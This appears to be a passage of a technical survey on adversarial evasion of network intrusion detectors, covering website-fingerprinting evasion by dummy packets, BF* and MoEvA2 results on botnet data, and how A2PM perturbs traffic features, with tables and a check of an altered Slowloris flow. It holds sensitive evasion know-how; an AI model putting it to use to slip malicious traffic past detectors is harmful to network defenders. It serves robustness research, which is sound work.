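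Greedy search can still get stuck when the detector is a decision tree. Suppose the tree labels a flow benign only if it has at least 13 packets and lasts at least 3 seconds. Reaching one threshold alone may leave the output unchanged, so greedy search has no basis for choosing that first change. Uniform-cost search would find the combination because it explores changes in order of total cost, whether or not each one improves the output.

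### Hiding which website a user visits

Kulynych and colleagues' other experiment was on network traffic, specifically website fingerprinting, in which an observer such as a censor guesses from the pattern of encrypted packets which site someone is visiting. The roles are reversed here, because evading the classifier protects the user. The classifier was a support vector machine that decided whether a trace, the sequence of packets in one visit, came from a censored site. Its features were the number of packets in each direction and 100 running packet counts, and it was 97.8% accurate.

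Kulynych and colleagues allowed only one change, inserting a dummy packet in either direction between two existing packets, at a cost of 1 per packet. They altered the packet sequence and then extracted the features again, so the counts always agreed with one another. But the number of added packets no longer matched a simple distance between feature rows, so they could not use the heuristic that guarantees a minimum-cost result. They used hill climbing instead, guided by the classifier's score.

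The attack succeeded on all 577 traces, which averaged 1,750 packets. It added 12 dummy packets on average and never more than 52, and took 0.8 seconds per trace. Random insertion succeeded almost as often but needed more packets. Existing defences added as many as 3,000 packets, and all but one of them hid only 70% to 80% of the traces.

These figures are upper limits on the minimum overhead needed for evasion, because hill climbing may miss a smaller one. They also assume that both ends of the connection recognise and discard the dummy packets. The search works on a completed trace, while a real defence would have to insert packets before the rest of the visit had happened. Even so, the experiment shows that a discrete search can be quick and keep its features consistent when it changes packets instead of rows of computed features.

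### BF\* on the CTU-13 botnet data

In their 2024 comparison, Simonetto and colleagues ran BF\* and MoEvA2 on the same five networks with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. BF\* handled whole numbers and categories but not relations among features.

| Model | Robust accuracy before the attack | After BF\* | After MoEvA2 | Seconds for BF\* | Seconds for MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 96.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 816 | 157 |
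| RLN | 97.8% | 97.5% | 94.0% | 12 | 98 |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 924 | 107 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 371 | 98 |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 548 | 105 |

TabNet's result is surprising because BF\* ignores all 360 relations. However, BF\* changes one feature at a time, so it can leave most relations unaffected. TabNet may depend heavily on a few features that can change without breaking any rule, though the study doesn't report which features BF\* changed. RLN's drop is equivalent to about one botnet row.

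RLN was also the only model on which BF\* was faster than MoEvA2. BF\* may have quickly found rows that fooled RLN and stopped, and the validity check then rejected those rows. Counting the misclassified rows before that check would show whether this happened. On the other four models, BF\* took about four to nine times as long as MoEvA2. On intensive-care data, BF\* took 10,472 seconds to attack TabNet, while MoEvA2 took 77.

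Across all four datasets and five models, BF\* succeeded on only five original rows where both CAPGD and MoEvA2 failed. Its search didn't account for the relations between features, so these results don't show how well graph search would do if every move recalculated the dependent features.

### How A2PM changes a row

*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) presents A2PM, which learns the values found in each class of traffic, randomly alters malicious rows within those limits, and tries again on the rows the detector still catches. It does not search for the minimal change. A2PM needs the detector's predicted labels but no gradient, so it works on both trees and neural networks.

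Numeric features use an interval pattern. For each class, it records every feature's minimum $m$ and maximum $M$, then changes a value by

$$P = (M - m)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number, between 0.1 and 0.3 by default. Suppose the flows in one class have between 4 and 44 packets. A flow of 10 packets then gains or loses between 4 and 12. If the pattern tries to remove 12, it stops at the minimum of 4. The analyst can require whole numbers for features such as packet counts.

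Categorical features use a combination pattern, which records the combinations of values that occur in each class and replaces a row's values with one of them. The analyst can lock some features, such as the port and protocol, so that the replacement comes only from combinations seen with the same locked values.

A2PM can also update its intervals as new traffic arrives, by averaging the old limits with those of the latest batch. The new intervals can exclude real flows. For example, with equal weights, a maximum of 1,000 packets falls to 600 after a batch whose largest flow has 200, even though earlier flows had 1,000.

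### Results on enterprise and IoT traffic

Vitorino and colleagues used parts of IoT-23 and of CIC-IDS2017, which represents an office network. Each part has over a million flows. On each dataset they attacked a neural network with two hidden layers and a random forest of 100 trees. They kept the protocol and port fixed on both datasets, and also the service on IoT-23. Each attack ran for up to 50 rounds. The intervals and combinations came from the test flows, which a real attacker wouldn't normally have.

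On CIC-IDS2017, both detectors correctly classified over 99% of malicious flows before the attack. When the goal was a "benign" label, one round lowered accuracy by about 15% for the neural network and 33% for the forest. After 50 rounds, both had very low accuracy. On IoT-23, the neural network's accuracy took 43 rounds to fall below 50%, while the forest's levelled off at about 86%. The forest was easier to fool at first on CIC-IDS2017 but harder on IoT-23, so the results don't support a general claim that trees are more or less robust.

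A2PM generated ten altered rows in 1.7 milliseconds on CIC-IDS2017 and 2.4 milliseconds on IoT-23. This is far faster than FENCE, which needs 0.95 seconds for one example, though the tests used different hardware and a row may need many A2PM rounds before it evades detection. The speed makes A2PM convenient for adversarial training. After Vitorino and colleagues added one altered copy of each malicious flow to the training data, the forest on CIC-IDS2017 kept its 99.91% accuracy throughout the attack. A2PM generated the altered examples for both training and testing, so this result is weak evidence of protection against a different attack.

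Later tests of the method kept the same approach but allowed fewer attempts. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) allowed up to 30 per flow, and *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) allowed 15. *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection* (2024) compared tree-based detectors trained on different features and reported very good results from timing features alone.

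### What ranges and observed combinations guarantee

Interval patterns keep each numerical feature within the range found in the data for its class. Like the class-wise bounds in the 2021 study of learned constraints, they have the weakness of checking one feature at a time. The range can also permit very large changes. If one flow in a class lasts 100 seconds and the rest last less than one second, the default settings change a duration by about 10 to 30 seconds. A2PM has no other perturbation budget, so its results aren't comparable with the success rates of attacks limited to a small, fixed distance.

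Combination patterns give a stronger guarantee, because every new set of categories has occurred in a real flow of the same class. Like the Adaptive JSMA's co-occurrence rules, they depend on clean data and exclude valid combinations that don't appear in it.

Neither pattern preserves the arithmetic relationships between features. Vitorino and colleagues picked one altered Slowloris flow at random and judged it to be valid traffic that still served the attack's purpose. Its timing features can be checked against one another because the number of packets should equal the duration times the packet rate, and also one more than the duration divided by the average gap between packets. The last two columns are calculated from the published values.

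| Flow | Duration (seconds) | Packets per second | Average gap (seconds) | Packets implied by the rate | Packets implied by the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 109.03 | 0.0825 | 13.60 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| After A2PM | 119.05 | 0.0429 | 19.37 | 5.1 | 7.1 |

The original flow's values are consistent, but no packet count fits the altered ones. Each new value is plausible for a Slowloris flow on its own, but together they contradict each other. *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection* (Vitorino, 2023) nevertheless concluded that A2PM's examples were valid and true to their attack class.

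A flow's numerical and categorical features can also contradict each other. In an altered IoT-23 flow, A2PM changed the connection state to S0, which means a computer tried to connect and got no reply. S0 does occur in this class of attack, but it would contradict any bytes the row lists as received from the other side.

An analyst could put numeric features into a combination pattern, so that A2PM (*Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method*) copies packets, bytes and duration together from a real flow. The copied values would be consistent with each other, but the attack could use only sets of values already in the data, and any interval pattern applied afterwards could make them inconsistent again. A2PM also accepts custom patterns, according to its documentation. A custom pattern that recalculated the means and rates before the detector classified each altered row would remove contradictions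 like the one in the Slowloris flow.
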